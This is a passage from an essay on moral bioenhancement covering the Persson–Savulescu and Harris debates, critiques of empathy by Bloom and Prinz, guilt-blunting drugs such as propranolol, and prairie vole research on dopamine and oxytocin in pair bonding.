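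The argument also depends on a premise missing from the five claims, that ordinary moral education can't improve people enough. Persson and Savulescu say that people have improved very little morally since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with the advance of technology. They think this is because people must not only know what is good but also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and bias. Harris thinks that education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism in the last hundred years. Persson and Savulescu suspect that much of this reduction is a façade, and mention Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Yet they also quote Steven Pinker's estimate that wars in the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. Pinker's figure suggests that something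 other than drugs has already made people much less violent. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons have become more dangerous at the same time. That is a reason to want faster moral progress, but it doesn't show that the old methods fail.

Persson and Savulescu argue that biology could help, citing the similarity of identical twins in their sense of justice and altruism, and evidence that women on average have more empathy than men. They suggest making men more like women in empathy and aggression, or more like the men who already resemble women in these respects. Even if the biology is right, no existing drug does this, and they admit that finding one may take too long.

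Harris reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to hold back drugs that improve thinking until moral enhancement is ready, and objects that people would die because of the delay. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay would also threaten the development of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended waiting, since they need science to find the drugs. For now, they are calling for urgent research.

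### Freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks that doing good must be a choice, and that a person who is unable to do wrong doesn't have that choice. He writes, "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He hopes he would choose freedom over survival if he had to give up one of them.

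Persson and Savulescu reply that such drugs would leave us free, whether or not freedom is compatible with our choices being fully determined by causes. If it is compatible, a drug that made us do what we think good more often would leave us as free as a very good person is now. If it isn't, our freedom limits what any drug can do. The second part of this argument is weak, because a strong enough drug might destroy that kind of freedom instead of being limited by it. Their comparison with ordinary good people is more persuasive. A kind woman may find it psychologically impossible to torture a child, but we don't think that she lacks freedom or that her kindness is worthless.

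Persson and Savulescu also use a thought experiment called the God Machine, which they defend against Harris in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016). The machine is an immensely powerful computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to do something morally atrocious. They argue that people would still have extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies taking away the freedom to make such decisions.

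The machine never interferes with a woman who never thinks of murdering anyone. She is no longer free to fall, in Harris's sense, but she treats people well for the same reasons as before, and it is hard to believe that her conduct has lost its worth because a computer she never triggers is watching. A man about to decide on a murder does lose a choice, but the machine saves his victim's life.

Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything can count as a moral enhancement if it stops people from choosing to try to be good. He seems right about the would-be murderer. The God Machine protects the victim by controlling what the man does, but he still wants what he wanted before, so the example is little help in deciding whether someone should accept a drug that changes what he wants. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests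 that an Aristotelian version of the freedom objection might hold despite the God Machine example. But he thinks its defenders must still explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than people doing right, and neither Milton nor Harris gives much of an answer.

Harris is less absolute about freedom than his article suggests. In his 2013 debate with Savulescu in Belgrade, he agreed there might be good reasons to make moral enhancement compulsory if it were safe and effective, but he doubted it would be either. He said that a mother may need rage to defend her child, and that a drug against violence could take it from her. Similarly, a drug that weakened a racist's aversions might also weaken a decent person's aversion to torturers. Douglas assumed a pill that makes a selective edit, changing only what needs changing, while Harris expects any real drug to make a general one.

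He also worries that current interventions would make people rush to help someone in pain in front of them and think less about those in greater need elsewhere. This is a serious problem for Persson and Savulescu, who complained that people care too much about those nearby. In *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson acknowledge a similar risk, since oxytocin may promote cooperation only within a person's own group.

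Persson and Savulescu accept that there are risks, but say the cognitive enhancement Harris supports has risks too. They think a sense of justice would keep anger in proportion to the offence. Harris fears that a drug against racism could weaken family ties, and they reply that strengthening altruism and justice would weaken those ties to some extent, but that this would be no loss where the ties lead to nepotism. This is a large concession, because it means their programme would strengthen one social drive partly at the expense of another, and many parents would refuse it for that reason alone.

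### Agar and the danger of too much

Nicholas Agar argued in 2015 that moral bioenhancement is dangerous because it would upset the balance among the capacities that moral judgement depends on. Drake (2016), in *Is Moral Bioenhancement Dangerous?*, sets out his argument and replies to it. Agar thinks these capacities include broad empathy for many people, deep empathy for a few familiar ones, reasoning, and the commitment to act on one's conclusions, and that normal people have them in balance. More empathy might improve a psychopath's judgement, but it would worsen the judgement of someone who already has a normal amount, because "excesses are as bad as deficiencies".

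One of Agar's examples is a mother who steals a dialysis machine from a hospital and sells it on eBay to pay for a better education for her child. She loves her child, but she gives far too much weight to the idea that parents should put their children first. Agar thinks enhancing empathy could have this effect.

Drake objects that Agar considers only deficient, normal and excessive levels, and forgets that some people are exceptionally good. Empathy varies continuously, so a person could gain some and still be well within the normal range. Archbishop Desmond Tutu struggled not to cry aloud when victims testified at South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation hearings. His empathy, which extended to the white guards and officers, seems to have improved his judgement. Women on average have more empathy than men and give more to charity, and nobody thinks this makes their moral judgement worse.

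Drake also doubts that Agar should trust normal judgement. He describes a parent with $160,000 whose child can go to MIT for $40,000 a year or Penn State for $30,000. Over four years, Penn State would save $40,000, enough to inoculate 2,815 children in sub-Saharan Africa, at $14.21 each, against diseases that kill and disable. The parent chooses MIT. People make choices like this all the time, and if we judge by the consequences, this one is much worse than stealing a dialysis machine.

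Drake shows that having more empathy than normal doesn't have to mean having too much. He doesn't claim to have shown that moral bioenhancement is safe, and his examples leave room for doubt. A drug might supply empathy like Tutu's without the lifetime of judgement that went with it. The parent in Drake's second case already has plenty of deep empathy, and more of it would make the problem worse. Broader concern would help, so a drug that strengthened empathy in general might do good or harm depending on which kind it strengthened most. Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, similarly warns that a drug that made individuals much more cooperative would probably make groups less willing to cooperate with each other, because people would favour their own side.

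### Whether anyone knows which motive is better

*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes another worry from Agar. If we can't agree on which mental processes matter to morality, we may never agree that a drug has improved anyone's morality. Douglas admits that the better motive depends on the person and their role. A judge may need legal reasoning where a parent needs love, and someone already overwhelmed by sympathy would hardly benefit from more.

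Savulescu, Douglas and Persson reply that moral theories overlap more than this suggests. Almost all of them forbid killing an innocent person in ordinary circumstances. Most could accept a duty of easy rescue, which applies when a small sacrifice would greatly benefit someone else and harm nobody. Both rules require a person to put others, or morality itself, ahead of his own interests at least sometimes. So a drug that made a very selfish person more willing to do this would morally improve him according to nearly any theory.

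Savulescu and colleagues then give a counterexample to the simple view that people become better when they are more willing to sacrifice themselves for others. Heinrich Himmler reportedly told his masseur that it would be a great burden for him to "cleanse the soil" for future Germans. He saw mass murder as a sacrifice. More willingness to sacrifice himself for others would have made him worse, because he thought Jewish lives counted for nothing. They conclude that strengthening this willingness improves people only if their other beliefs are not too badly mistaken.

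Moral theories agree more clearly on weakening some drives than on strengthening others. Even a follower of Kant, who thinks that moral action comes from reason, can agree that rage prevents people from reasoning, as *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* points out. There is no such agreement about how much empathy is best. In the Belgrade debate, Savulescu said that we need both science and ethics to find out whether people now have too much or too little, and that we might have to reduce it if they have too much. Someone who accepts the case for moral bioenhancement could therefore end up with less empathy.

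### The bootstrapping problem

Suppose a drug made people more compassionate, and everyone agreed that this was good. The obvious reason to take it, that other people would suffer less, would mean little to a man who hardly cares whether others suffer. He would appreciate that reason only after taking the drug. Persson and Savulescu expect the people who most need moral enhancement to be the least inclined to use it, as Time did with Clark's drug. This is why they say it should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", in a passage that Carter (2015) quotes in *Putting a Price on Empathy*.

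Carter suggests that most people wouldn't volunteer to take such a drug because they wouldn't think they needed it. Of those who do need it, some may not realise anything is wrong with them, some may know and not care, and some may enjoy being as they are. Someone who doesn't realise he hurts others might change his mind if his wife or friends told him, provided he cares about them. Telling someone who already knows and doesn't care won't persuade him, and someone who enjoys being as he is has a reason to refuse.

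The problem is less severe for reactive aggression. A man who hits people when he loses his temper may be horrified an hour later. He decides whether to take the drug when he is calm, so he can judge his rage by his other motives, much as Smith does. He might forget to take it or talk himself out of it, but he has a reason to start. A bully who plans his attacks doesn't regret them afterwards, so he lacks that reason.

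One way around the problem is to appeal to a motive the person already has. Vojin Rakić, whose proposal Carter discusses, would keep moral enhancement voluntary and reward those who accept it with tax reductions, retirement benefits, preference under affirmative action and schooling allowances for their children. A man who cares nothing for strangers may still want a lower tax bill, or love his daughter enough to want her school fees paid. The compassion he acquired could still have value, even though he sought it for other reasons. Douglas describes a neo-Nazi whose motives improve as a result of something he does out of hatred. He goes to a rally to protest against Jews moving to his city, is sickened by the other marchers and impressed by the Jewish onlookers, and comes away hating Jews much less.

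Critics disagree about whether such rewards leave people free to refuse. Carter cites Michael Selgelid, who says that a forgone reward is a cost like any other, and Wertheimer and Miller, who say that a genuine offer can never coerce. She worries more that people would find it offensive to put a price on empathy or kindness, especially since participants in one survey saw these traits as central to who they are. She may well be right, but her objection applies mainly to people who value such traits. A man who doesn't care about empathy has less reason to mind being paid to acquire it. It is harder to say whether he would keep taking a daily pill once the payments stopped. He might if the drug was still working, because he would now care about the people he might hurt. But if he missed enough doses, he could lose that concern and with it his reason to start again.

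### Compulsion

Savulescu's position in the debate is more cautious than the remark about fluoride. He thinks letting people choose is easiest, and gives the parole offers to sex offenders as an example. But he would make an intervention compulsory, as education is, if it were very effective, safe and uncontroversially good.

The comparison with education is weaker than it looks. Most societies make children go to school but don't make adults hold the values taught there. Children can also question what a teacher tells them, and many later reject it. A drug that changed their motives directly would give them less chance to do so. Compulsion also has to wait, by Savulescu's own test, until there is little controversy about what makes a motive better.

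Compulsion also doesn't solve the bootstrapping problem, because somebody has to want to impose the drug. Andersson (2014) raises this objection to the whole programme in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. He asks why people who are too selfish and short-sighted to accept higher fuel taxes for the sake of the climate would vote for a law that required them to care more.

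This is a good objection, though perhaps not a decisive one. People sometimes vote for taxes that they would never pay voluntarily, because the law makes everyone else pay too. A moderately compassionate majority might accept a compulsory drug for the same reason, and it wouldn't need the consent of the least compassionate. But it could impose the drug only in its own country. Rival governments might refuse to follow, fearing that kinder citizens would make their countries easier to attack. The lone scientist with a lethal virus, who was the main reason compulsion seemed necessary, would have a strong motive to avoid the drug and might be clever enough to succeed.

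### Who would add a drive, and who would keep one

The bootstrapping problem suggests that a mind without compassion wouldn't add it out of concern for others. Two of Douglas's examples show when such a mind could still have a selfish reason to add it. He used them to answer the worry that people with good motives would tempt others to exploit them.

Two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catches so that the stocks can recover. Neither can see what the other catches, but each can see the other's motives. If Jack's motives are good he always keeps to the quota, and if they are bad he always overfishes. Jim does whatever pays him best. Sally and Sam are in the same position, except that Sam values future stocks differently. These are the returns to the two self-interested fishermen:

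| | If the other keeps the quota | If the other overfishes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jim keeps the quota | 10 | 5 |
| Jim overfishes | 11 | 1 |
| Sam keeps the quota | 10 | 1 |
| Sam overfishes | 9 | 5 |

Jim overfishes if he sees that Jack is good, because he gets 11 instead of 10. If he sees that Jack is bad, he keeps to the quota and gets 5 instead of 1. Jack has the same payoffs as Jim, so becoming good would cut Jack's own return from 11 to 5, and a selfish Jack would refuse the pill.

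Sam does the opposite. He keeps to the quota if Sally is good and overfishes if she is bad. Sally has the same payoffs as Jim, so becoming good would raise her return from 1 to 10. Even if she cared only about herself, she would have reason to take the pill.

But this depends on whether Sam can see her motives. If she could fool him into thinking she was good, she could overfish while he kept to the quota, and get 11. So a selfish mind has reason to acquire moral motives when others can tell whether those motives are genuine and will treat it better if they are. People can rarely read each other that well, and someone who lacks compassion will often find it easier to fake than to acquire.

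A mind that already has compassion has a reason to keep it, because it can foresee that it would otherwise leave people to suffer, and it cares about them. Fabiano argues that large changes to moral motives tend to reinforce themselves and may be irreversible. That would apply to losing compassion as well as gaining it, since someone who had lost it would no longer have this reason to want it back. He also thinks that people who had become more cooperative would be more disposed to modify themselves further. If so, a compassionate mind might keep strengthening its compassion until it reached the kind of excess that Agar fears.

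None of this guarantees that compassionate people would stay as they are. Someone in Jack's position is worse off every day because of his good motives, and he might give them up if he also cared enough about his own catch. Other drives are easier to lose, because a person's drives don't all influence his decision about an edit equally. A man can decide to remove his temper while he is calm, but a parent considering a drug against favouritism still loves the child while deciding. A compassionate nurse might also want less affective empathy if sharing her patients' distress makes her worse at looking after them.

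## The argument for weakening empathy, guilt and compassion

The psychologist Paul Bloom's argument supports a nurse who wants to share less of her patients' distress. He published a book called *Against Empathy* in 2016, while at Yale. In a talk about the book, Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), he says he opposes affective empathy as a moral guide. He favours compassion, though some people took the book's title as an attack on kindness. He also has nothing against understanding what other people think and feel, but he considers that skill morally neutral because con men and torturers have it too.

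Bloom and those who agree with him have looked carefully at empathy, which most people think is good, and want less of it. Their example gives some reason to doubt that a mind that could edit itself would keep its social drives.

### Where empathy misleads

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. His best example is an experiment by the psychologist Dan Batson about a dying eight-year-old called Sheri Summers. A treatment would ease her pain, but she is low on the waiting list, and the children above her have waited longer or need it more. Everyone in the experiment knew that moving her up would make another child wait longer. Most people who imagined running the hospital left the list alone. Others who heard the same story but were told to imagine how she felt tended to move her up.

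We also tend to feel more empathy for people who are like us. Prinz (2011), in another paper called *Against Empathy*, cites a brain-imaging study in which white and Chinese participants each responded more to the pain of their own group. Bloom describes a similar study in which male football fans watched another man get an electric shock. Their brains responded much as they did to their own pain if he supported their team, but if he supported the rival team, that response was weaker and areas associated with pleasure became active. Attractive victims also get more sympathy, and a single victim can get more than a crowd. When Natalee Holloway, a young American, disappeared in Aruba in 2005, the networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the killing in Darfur.

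Empathy can make people more violent. Bloom and his colleagues told people about an imaginary atrocity in which kidnappers tortured and killed journalists, and asked how the American government should respond. The more empathetic people were, the more force they favored. This is a problem for anyone who would try to make people peaceful with a drug that increases empathy.

Prinz, a philosopher, goes further than Bloom and hopes for "the extirpation of empathy" from our judgements about distant people. He would decide where to send aid by comparing needs, costs and long-term results. He relies on anger at injustice, guilt, pleasure in helping, and concern to motivate people. Concern responds to what someone needs, whatever that person feels, so it makes us worry about an addict who is enjoying his drug, whereas empathy might make us share his pleasure.

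Prinz and Bloom want to take empathy out of decisions about aid or punishment but keep it in private life. Prinz says he isn't challenging its value in friendship, and Bloom enjoys it in fiction, sport, sex and watching his children discover fireworks. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *Empathy, anger and richness of life*, notes that Bloom's case is mainly practical and less absolute than his slogans. A drug that dulled empathy everywhere would also take away the empathy they value.

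### Whether compassion can manage without it

Current Affairs' *Empathy* (2017) argues that Bloom's definition is idiosyncratic, since people who praise empathy usually mean something that includes compassion. That is a fair objection to his book's title. But a drug that dulled shared pain would have the same effects however we defined empathy, and we would still want to know how it affected compassion.

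Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, think weakening empathy would put compassion at risk. They accept nearly all of Bloom's complaints about bias but point out that compassion has the same faults. We feel more of it for friends than for strangers, and more for one named child than for a million anonymous ones. They think this is because empathy is the source of compassion. On their account, empathising means vividly imagining what someone else feels, and this motivates us because an imagined pain resembles a real one. Without empathy, we might stop caring about other people, or even about our own future pain.

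Persson and Savulescu would rather discipline empathy with reason. We can't imagine the suffering of a million people, but we can deliberately imagine that of one person picked at random and remind ourselves that everyone else's is just as real. Nobody would make that effort without already caring a little, and they think spontaneous empathy supplies that initial concern. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, also answers Prinz by defending regulated empathy.

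The disagreement is largely about psychology and remains unsettled. If compassion and empathy are biased in the same way, one may produce the other, or evolution may have shaped both to favour people nearby. Bloom says that one- and two-year-olds show plenty of kindness, while empathy in his sense develops later and less reliably. He also cites research by the neuroscientist Tania Singer with the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard, which found that empathy exhausts people and compassion energises them. That is encouraging, but Ricard's compassion comes from long practice in meditation, so we can infer little from it about a young man who removes his empathy with a pill before he has learned to care about strangers in any other way.

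Bloom, the best-known critic of empathy, is more cautious when he imagines making an edit himself. Persson and Savulescu quote a passage in which he considers how he would genetically engineer a child. He would be wary of removing empathy, and would instead make sure that reason could direct or override it.

### What guilt is for

Guilt hurts too, and many people think it should. The dispute about blunting it began with propranolol, a common heart drug that seemed to make a memory less upsetting, without erasing it, if taken around the time of the event. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, imagined a man who sees a murder and immediately takes such a drug so that the scene won't haunt him. The Council feared that he would come to see the murder as more tolerable than it was. It also observed that nobody has more interest in blocking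 the painful memory of an evil act than the person who committed it.

On this view, guilt is part of understanding what one has done. A soldier who calmly remembers shooting a prisoner has the facts right but has missed something important about them. In *Combat Trauma and the Moral Risks of Memory Manipulating Drugs* (2010), the philosopher Elisa Hurley cited moral reasons of this kind in urging caution about giving these drugs to soldiers.

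The Council's critics pay more attention to what the memories do to people. The law professor Adam Kolber (2006), in *Therapeutic Forgetting*, argued that the Council's worries didn't justify broad restrictions. Henry, Fishman and Youngner (2007), in *Propranolol and the Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, thought some of the Council's fears belonged to a futuristic dystopia, and wanted research to go ahead with informed consent. They were more worried that drug companies would turn ordinary bad memories into an illness. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, say memory can be "a devastating shackle" for people such as traumatised soldiers and survivors of sexual assault.

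Guilt may be worth its pain only when it does some good. Prinz thinks it does good by motivating people to behave well. In an experiment he describes elsewhere, people who had given an innocent person electric shocks were much more willing to make fund-raising calls for charity. He also says that we avoid some acts because we expect to feel guilty afterwards. Persson and Savulescu object that anyone who expects to feel guilty must already think the act wrong, and so already has a motive to avoid it. They are right, but that motive may be weak. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint might know that he shouldn't fire yet and still need the dread of feeling guilty afterwards to hold him back.

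Neither view of guilt supports a single answer for all soldiers. A man whose friend died beside him in an ambush may feel guilty although he did nothing wrong. Prinz himself lists the guilt of blameless survivors as a case of moral emotion going wrong. This man's guilt misrepresents what happened, so even the Council's concern for truth gives him no reason to keep it. The man who shot the prisoner does have good reason to keep his guilt. A third soldier, who fired on a car that wouldn't stop and found a family inside, falls between these two. He may owe the survivors something, but he can't help them if he is too ill to leave his house.

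Timing makes the problem worse, because a drug that has to act while a memory is forming must be taken within hours, before anyone has established who was to blame. An army that gave it out before a battle would blunt guilt for things its soldiers hadn't yet done. Later trials have mostly failed to show that propranolol prevents post-traumatic stress disorder, so for now the argument is about a possible future drug. A treatment that worked months later would be much easier to defend, because the soldier could first find out what he had to feel guilty about.

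### Doctors who feel less

Doctors and nurses already reduce their response to suffering, mostly without drugs. In Doximity's *It's more emotionally efficient to keep your empathy at bay*, an obstetrician recalls that she used to get cramps each time she delivered a baby, which faded as she grew more confident. She no longer hears the screaming, but if a patient moans during a procedure she stops to ask whether she may go on. She seems to have lost much of her affective empathy and kept at least some concern for the patient. This isn't an edit, though, because it came with practice and nobody offered her a choice.

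The usual justification for weakening doctors' empathy is that patients benefit. An article in Scientific American suggests that suppressing the response to others' pain may help doctors concentrate on solving the clinical problem. Bloom says his uncle, who had cancer, liked doctors who were calm and confident and didn't mirror his anxiety. Another justification is fairness. BioEdge reports that the ethicist Eugenia Stefanello worries that doctors may feel more empathy for patients who resemble them.

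Other clinicians think Bloom goes too far. A psychiatrist replying to him in Boston Review admits that she couldn't help a grieving mother who described her son's body in the morgue if she imagined her own son there. Still, she thinks a reasonable amount of empathy helps in most appointments, and that patients want doctors who care about them. At the Carnegie Council, a former director of hospital social work said that the young doctors she saw burning out were those who felt less connection to their patients. Bloom answered that connection and understanding don't require sharing pain. He may be right, but a tired doctor may not be able to share less of a patient's pain without also losing some connection and understanding.

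The nurses described in Scientific American are a more troubling example, because they are the carers most likely to be weakening compassion itself. A study found that they coped with stress by dehumanising patients, which the article presumes makes them better at their jobs. It might make them faster, but a nurse who no longer quite sees a patient as a person not only shares less of his pain but also has less reason to notice that he is frightened or to come back when he calls.

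It is unclear how many clinicians prefer detachment. Cameron and Inzlicht (2019) repeatedly asked physicians and similar non-physicians to choose between empathising with someone who was suffering and staying detached, and reported no statistical difference between the two groups' choices. Making these choices in an experiment is very different from working a night shift, but the result doesn't suggest that medicine makes people want to feel less whenever they can.

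### Control over a drive

Douglas had already said that the better motive varies with the person and their role. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu add that it varies with the situation, so they think it is a mistake to ask whether people should have more empathy or less. A surgeon may need very little empathy during an operation and a good deal an hour later, when she talks to the family. The same goes for righteous anger and a sense of fairness. Raising or lowering such a trait in every situation is therefore an unreliable way to make anyone better.

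They would strengthen people's control over empathy, so that a person would know when it is morally desirable to feel empathy or act on it, and could feel or suppress it accordingly. They picture a drug as an aid to ordinary moral learning, taken by someone who has consented and keeps thinking critically about what he learns. One of their examples is a pill that makes Tolstoy's moral lessons more compelling while you read him. They don't claim that any existing drug meets their conditions.

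The ability to control empathy, guided by moral knowledge, is a better aim than simply having less empathy, and it fits what Bloom wanted for his engineered child. The difficulty then lies in the motives behind that control. An interrogator who could switch off his empathy at will would have half of the proposed ability, and he would be more dangerous for it. Including moral knowledge in the ability avoids this problem, but that knowledge is much harder to supply than a way to switch empathy off.

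Control also creates a problem, because a person who turns off a drive needs a reason to turn it back on. The surgeon who suppresses her empathy in the morning still cares about her patients, so she has a reason to let it return at noon. If she also suppressed her compassion, she would need another motive to restore it, such as habit, duty or love for someone at home.

### Reasons that come from other people and reasons that don't

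Most of these arguments for weakening social feelings appeal to another social concern. Bloom would weaken empathy's influence for the sake of the children above Sheri Summers on the waiting list. The calm doctor wants her patient to recover. Someone who accepts an edit for reasons like these is using one social drive to correct another, and has no reason to remove the first.

Other reasons are self-interested. A commander may want soldiers who feel no guilt because they will fight again the next day, and a salesman might earn more if he felt less sorry for customers who can't afford what he sells. These reasons apply to compassion as much as to empathy, since either can get in the way of winning or making money.

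One can often tell the two kinds of reason apart by asking whether the person would still want the edit if it helped nobody else. The salesman would, but Bloom's argument depends on the edit helping other people. A nurse close to burnout has both kinds of reason, because she wants to help her patients and to stop hurting. If she moved to a desk job, only the wish to stop hurting would remain, but that might well be enough for her to want the edit.

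Stated reasons for weakening empathy can mislead. In 2025 Elon Musk called empathy a weakness of Western civilisation, which sounds like concern for a very large number of people. The psychiatrist Moffic (2025) took him to mean that one should ignore empathy and do whatever is politically expedient, so the two disagree over whose good the remarks served.

The wish not to suffer is probably the most important of the non-social reasons, because affective empathy itself produces that wish. Persson and Savulescu note that someone who can do nothing for a person writhing in pain may move away so as not to see it. Editing his empathy would spare him the distress more thoroughly than moving away, though compassion might stop him from doing either. Affective empathy therefore seems easy to give up when it comes without much compassion.

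Compassion can also hurt. Persson and Savulescu concede that people who care greatly may find it crushing that they can relieve only a tiny part of the world's misery, but they reply that making moral people content isn't one of morality's aims. This reply will persuade people who put others' suffering ahead of their own peace of mind, but those people are the least likely to want their compassion weakened.

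## What drugs do to attachment, empathy and aggression in experiments

Anyone who wants to feel less of other people's pain without caring less about them needs a drug that changes one drive and leaves related drives unchanged. Bonnie would need one that ended her love for Rob without changing her love for anyone else. A drug's effect can spread from one drive to another or from one person to others. Researchers have rarely set out to measure this spread, but many of their experiments include a comparison that reveals some of it.

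### Forming a bond and guarding it

Most of the experimental evidence on drugs and attachment comes from the prairie vole, a small North American rodent. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, as only about 4 percent of mammal species do. To measure the bond, researchers put a vole in connected chambers for three hours, with its partner at one end and an opposite-sex stranger at the other, and time how long it spends beside each. A bonded vole huddles mostly with its partner and may attack the stranger. This preference also fades without any drug when the pair is separated. According to *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, it lasts through at least two weeks of separation but is weaker after four.

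Voles need dopamine to form a pair bond. Dopamine acts on two families of receptor, D1 and D2, in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Gingrich, Liu and colleagues found that mating raised dopamine there by about 50 percent in female voles, and that injecting a D2 blocker into the region kept them from forming a preference for their mates. Injecting the same drug into part of the frontal cortex did not prevent the preference. Aragona, Liu and colleagues (2003) found in *A Critical Role for Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine in Partner-Preference Formation* that haloperidol, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors, prevented the preference in males, and that apomorphine, which stimulates the receptors, produced it.

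Three years later, the same laboratory separated attachment from sex. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine differentially mediates the formation and maintenance of monogamous pair bonds*, Aragona, Liu and colleagues describe giving males 24 hours with a female they could mate with. Five males were injected with plain fluid and came to prefer their partners. Eight received a drug that stimulates D1 receptors and formed no preference, although they mated about as often (5.4 bouts on average, against 6.2). The experiment was small, but it fits Fisher's view that lust and attachment can occur separately.

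The woman on the internet forum already has a bond, so preventing one is of little use to her. The same paper also reports on males whose situation was closer to hers, having lived with a female for two weeks and made her pregnant. These males had about 60 percent more D1 receptors in the nucleus accumbens than unpaired males, and they attacked unfamiliar females. A D1 blocker abolished the attacks in a group of 13, while a D2 blocker made no difference. The treated males still moved normally and approached the strangers to sniff them. But the test put each male with a stranger, so it shows only that he stopped driving other females away, not that he cared any less for his own mate.

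The injections were also far more precise than a pill could be. A D2 stimulant produced a preference at a dose of 0.04 billionths of a gram when injected into the front of one part of the nucleus accumbens, but failed about half a millimetre further back. A swallowed drug would reach dopamine receptors throughout the brain, which do many other things. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that injecting a general dopamine blocker into the nucleus accumbens of mother rats makes them worse at licking their pups and carrying them back to the nest. The D1 blocker that stopped the male voles' attacks also impairs the carrying, though the D2 blocker doesn't. These results come from rats rather than voles, but they give some support to Bode's suspicion that romantic attachment and parental love share brain mechanisms.

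*Biological Contribution to Social Influences on Alcohol Drinking* explains that dopamine, oxytocin and vasopressin, which help voles bond, also affect how animals respond to alcohol and other drugs. The dopamine blocker haloperidol doesn't seem to stop voles from preferring a familiar companion of their own sex. A drug like it might therefore spare friendship while interfering with both romance and parenthood, a combination few people would choose.

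### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Until 2023 the evidence on oxytocin looked just as clear. Infusing it into the brains of female voles made them prefer a male, and a blocker prevented this. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that females given extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens became more affectionate to their partners and also took more care of unfamiliar pups. Voles groom a companion who has had a fright, and *A narrative review on oxytocin at the intersection of sleep, stress and social behaviour* reports that this consoling depends on oxytocin too. A drug that blocked oxytocin to weaken love might therefore also weaken something like sympathy.

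In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to create three lines of voles without a working oxytocin receptor. After seven days with a mate, males and females from all three lines huddled with their partner more than with a stranger, much as normal voles do. They also looked after their young, although the mothers raised fewer pups per litter and the pups weighed less at weaning, probably because the mothers released less milk. Three laboratories took part, and the result held in two versions of the preference test.

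Berendzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with the older drug studies. The blockers may have been less selective than people thought and acted on some other receptor as well, perhaps the one for vasopressin. Or voles that grow up without the oxytocin receptor may come to rely on a different pathway, although the researchers looked for the most obvious signs of this and found none. In that case, the drugs may have worked as intended, but one that weakened attachment at first might stop working after months of use as the brain adapted, though nobody has tested that.

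Later work showed that losing the oxytocin receptor does affect bonding, mainly its timing and exclusivity. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025), normal females preferred their partner after six hours together, and normal males did after five days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at those points, but females did after one day and males after seven. Even after bonding, females without the receptor were friendlier to a strange male than normal females were. The journal's reviewers called the evidence solid but wanted larger samples, since some groups had only about eight animals.

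The effect also differs by sex. In *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026) recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens while voles met a possible mate for the first time. Compared with normal voles of the same sex, females without the oxytocin receptor showed less interest in the male, while males without it showed more interest in the female. None of these males struck at her. A human drug with opposite effects in men and women would be difficult to prescribe. Many oxytocin studies have tested only men and would not detect such a difference.

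Losing the oxytocin receptor impairs voles' friendships more than their pair bonds. Sanders, writing for the University of California, describes experiments by Annaliese Beery and Alexis Black on friendships between voles of the same sex. Normal voles came to prefer a cage-mate after a day, while those without the receptor took up to a week. When the researchers put established companions into a group with strangers, normal voles at first stayed near the companion they knew, but voles without the receptor mixed with everybody at once. Females without the receptor still pressed a lever more for their mate than for a stranger, but they did not press more for a friend than for a stranger. Beery concludes that oxytocin affects whom a vole is social with more than how social it is.

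That makes the oxytocin receptor an odd target for an anti-love drug. Without it, a vole still becomes attached to its mate, but takes longer, defends the bond less and is a less loyal friend. If the same were true of people, a drug that blocked the receptor might make it easier for the woman on the forum to be with new men, which she wants, but she might still long for her ex.

### Antidepressants and romantic love

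No one has done the equivalent experiment on people, which would mean giving a drug to half of a group of volunteers in love and checking whether they loved their partners less. Langeslag thinks a love pill is a long way off partly for this reason. Brain scans show that regions rich in dopamine become more active when people look at pictures of the person they love, but this kind of scan can't show whether dopamine is being released. Most studies also compare how lovers respond to different pictures, but she would rather see lovers compared with people who aren't in love, or with themselves before they fell in love. She expects any drug that acts on the chemicals involved to have side effects, because those chemicals do so much else in the body.

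The closest available evidence comes from people who take selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common antidepressants. If love depends on low serotonin, as Fisher argued, these drugs ought to weaken it. Marazziti and colleagues (2014) surveyed 192 outpatients on long-term antidepressants. Men who took SSRIs reported more loss of love for their partners than men on an older type of antidepressant. Among women, the older type did more harm to their sex lives. But doctors had chosen the drugs rather than assigning them at random, and depression itself can make people feel less for their partners.

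In *SSRI use is not associated with the intensity of romantic love* (2025), Bode and three colleagues analysed a survey of about 800 young adults who said they were in love, some of whom were taking SSRIs. They found no association between SSRI use and the intensity of love, obsessive thinking about the loved one, commitment or how often the couple had sex. This counts against the simple serotonin theory. It is weaker evidence that SSRIs do not affect love, because the sample excluded anyone who had fallen out of love on the drug or had failed to fall in love at all.

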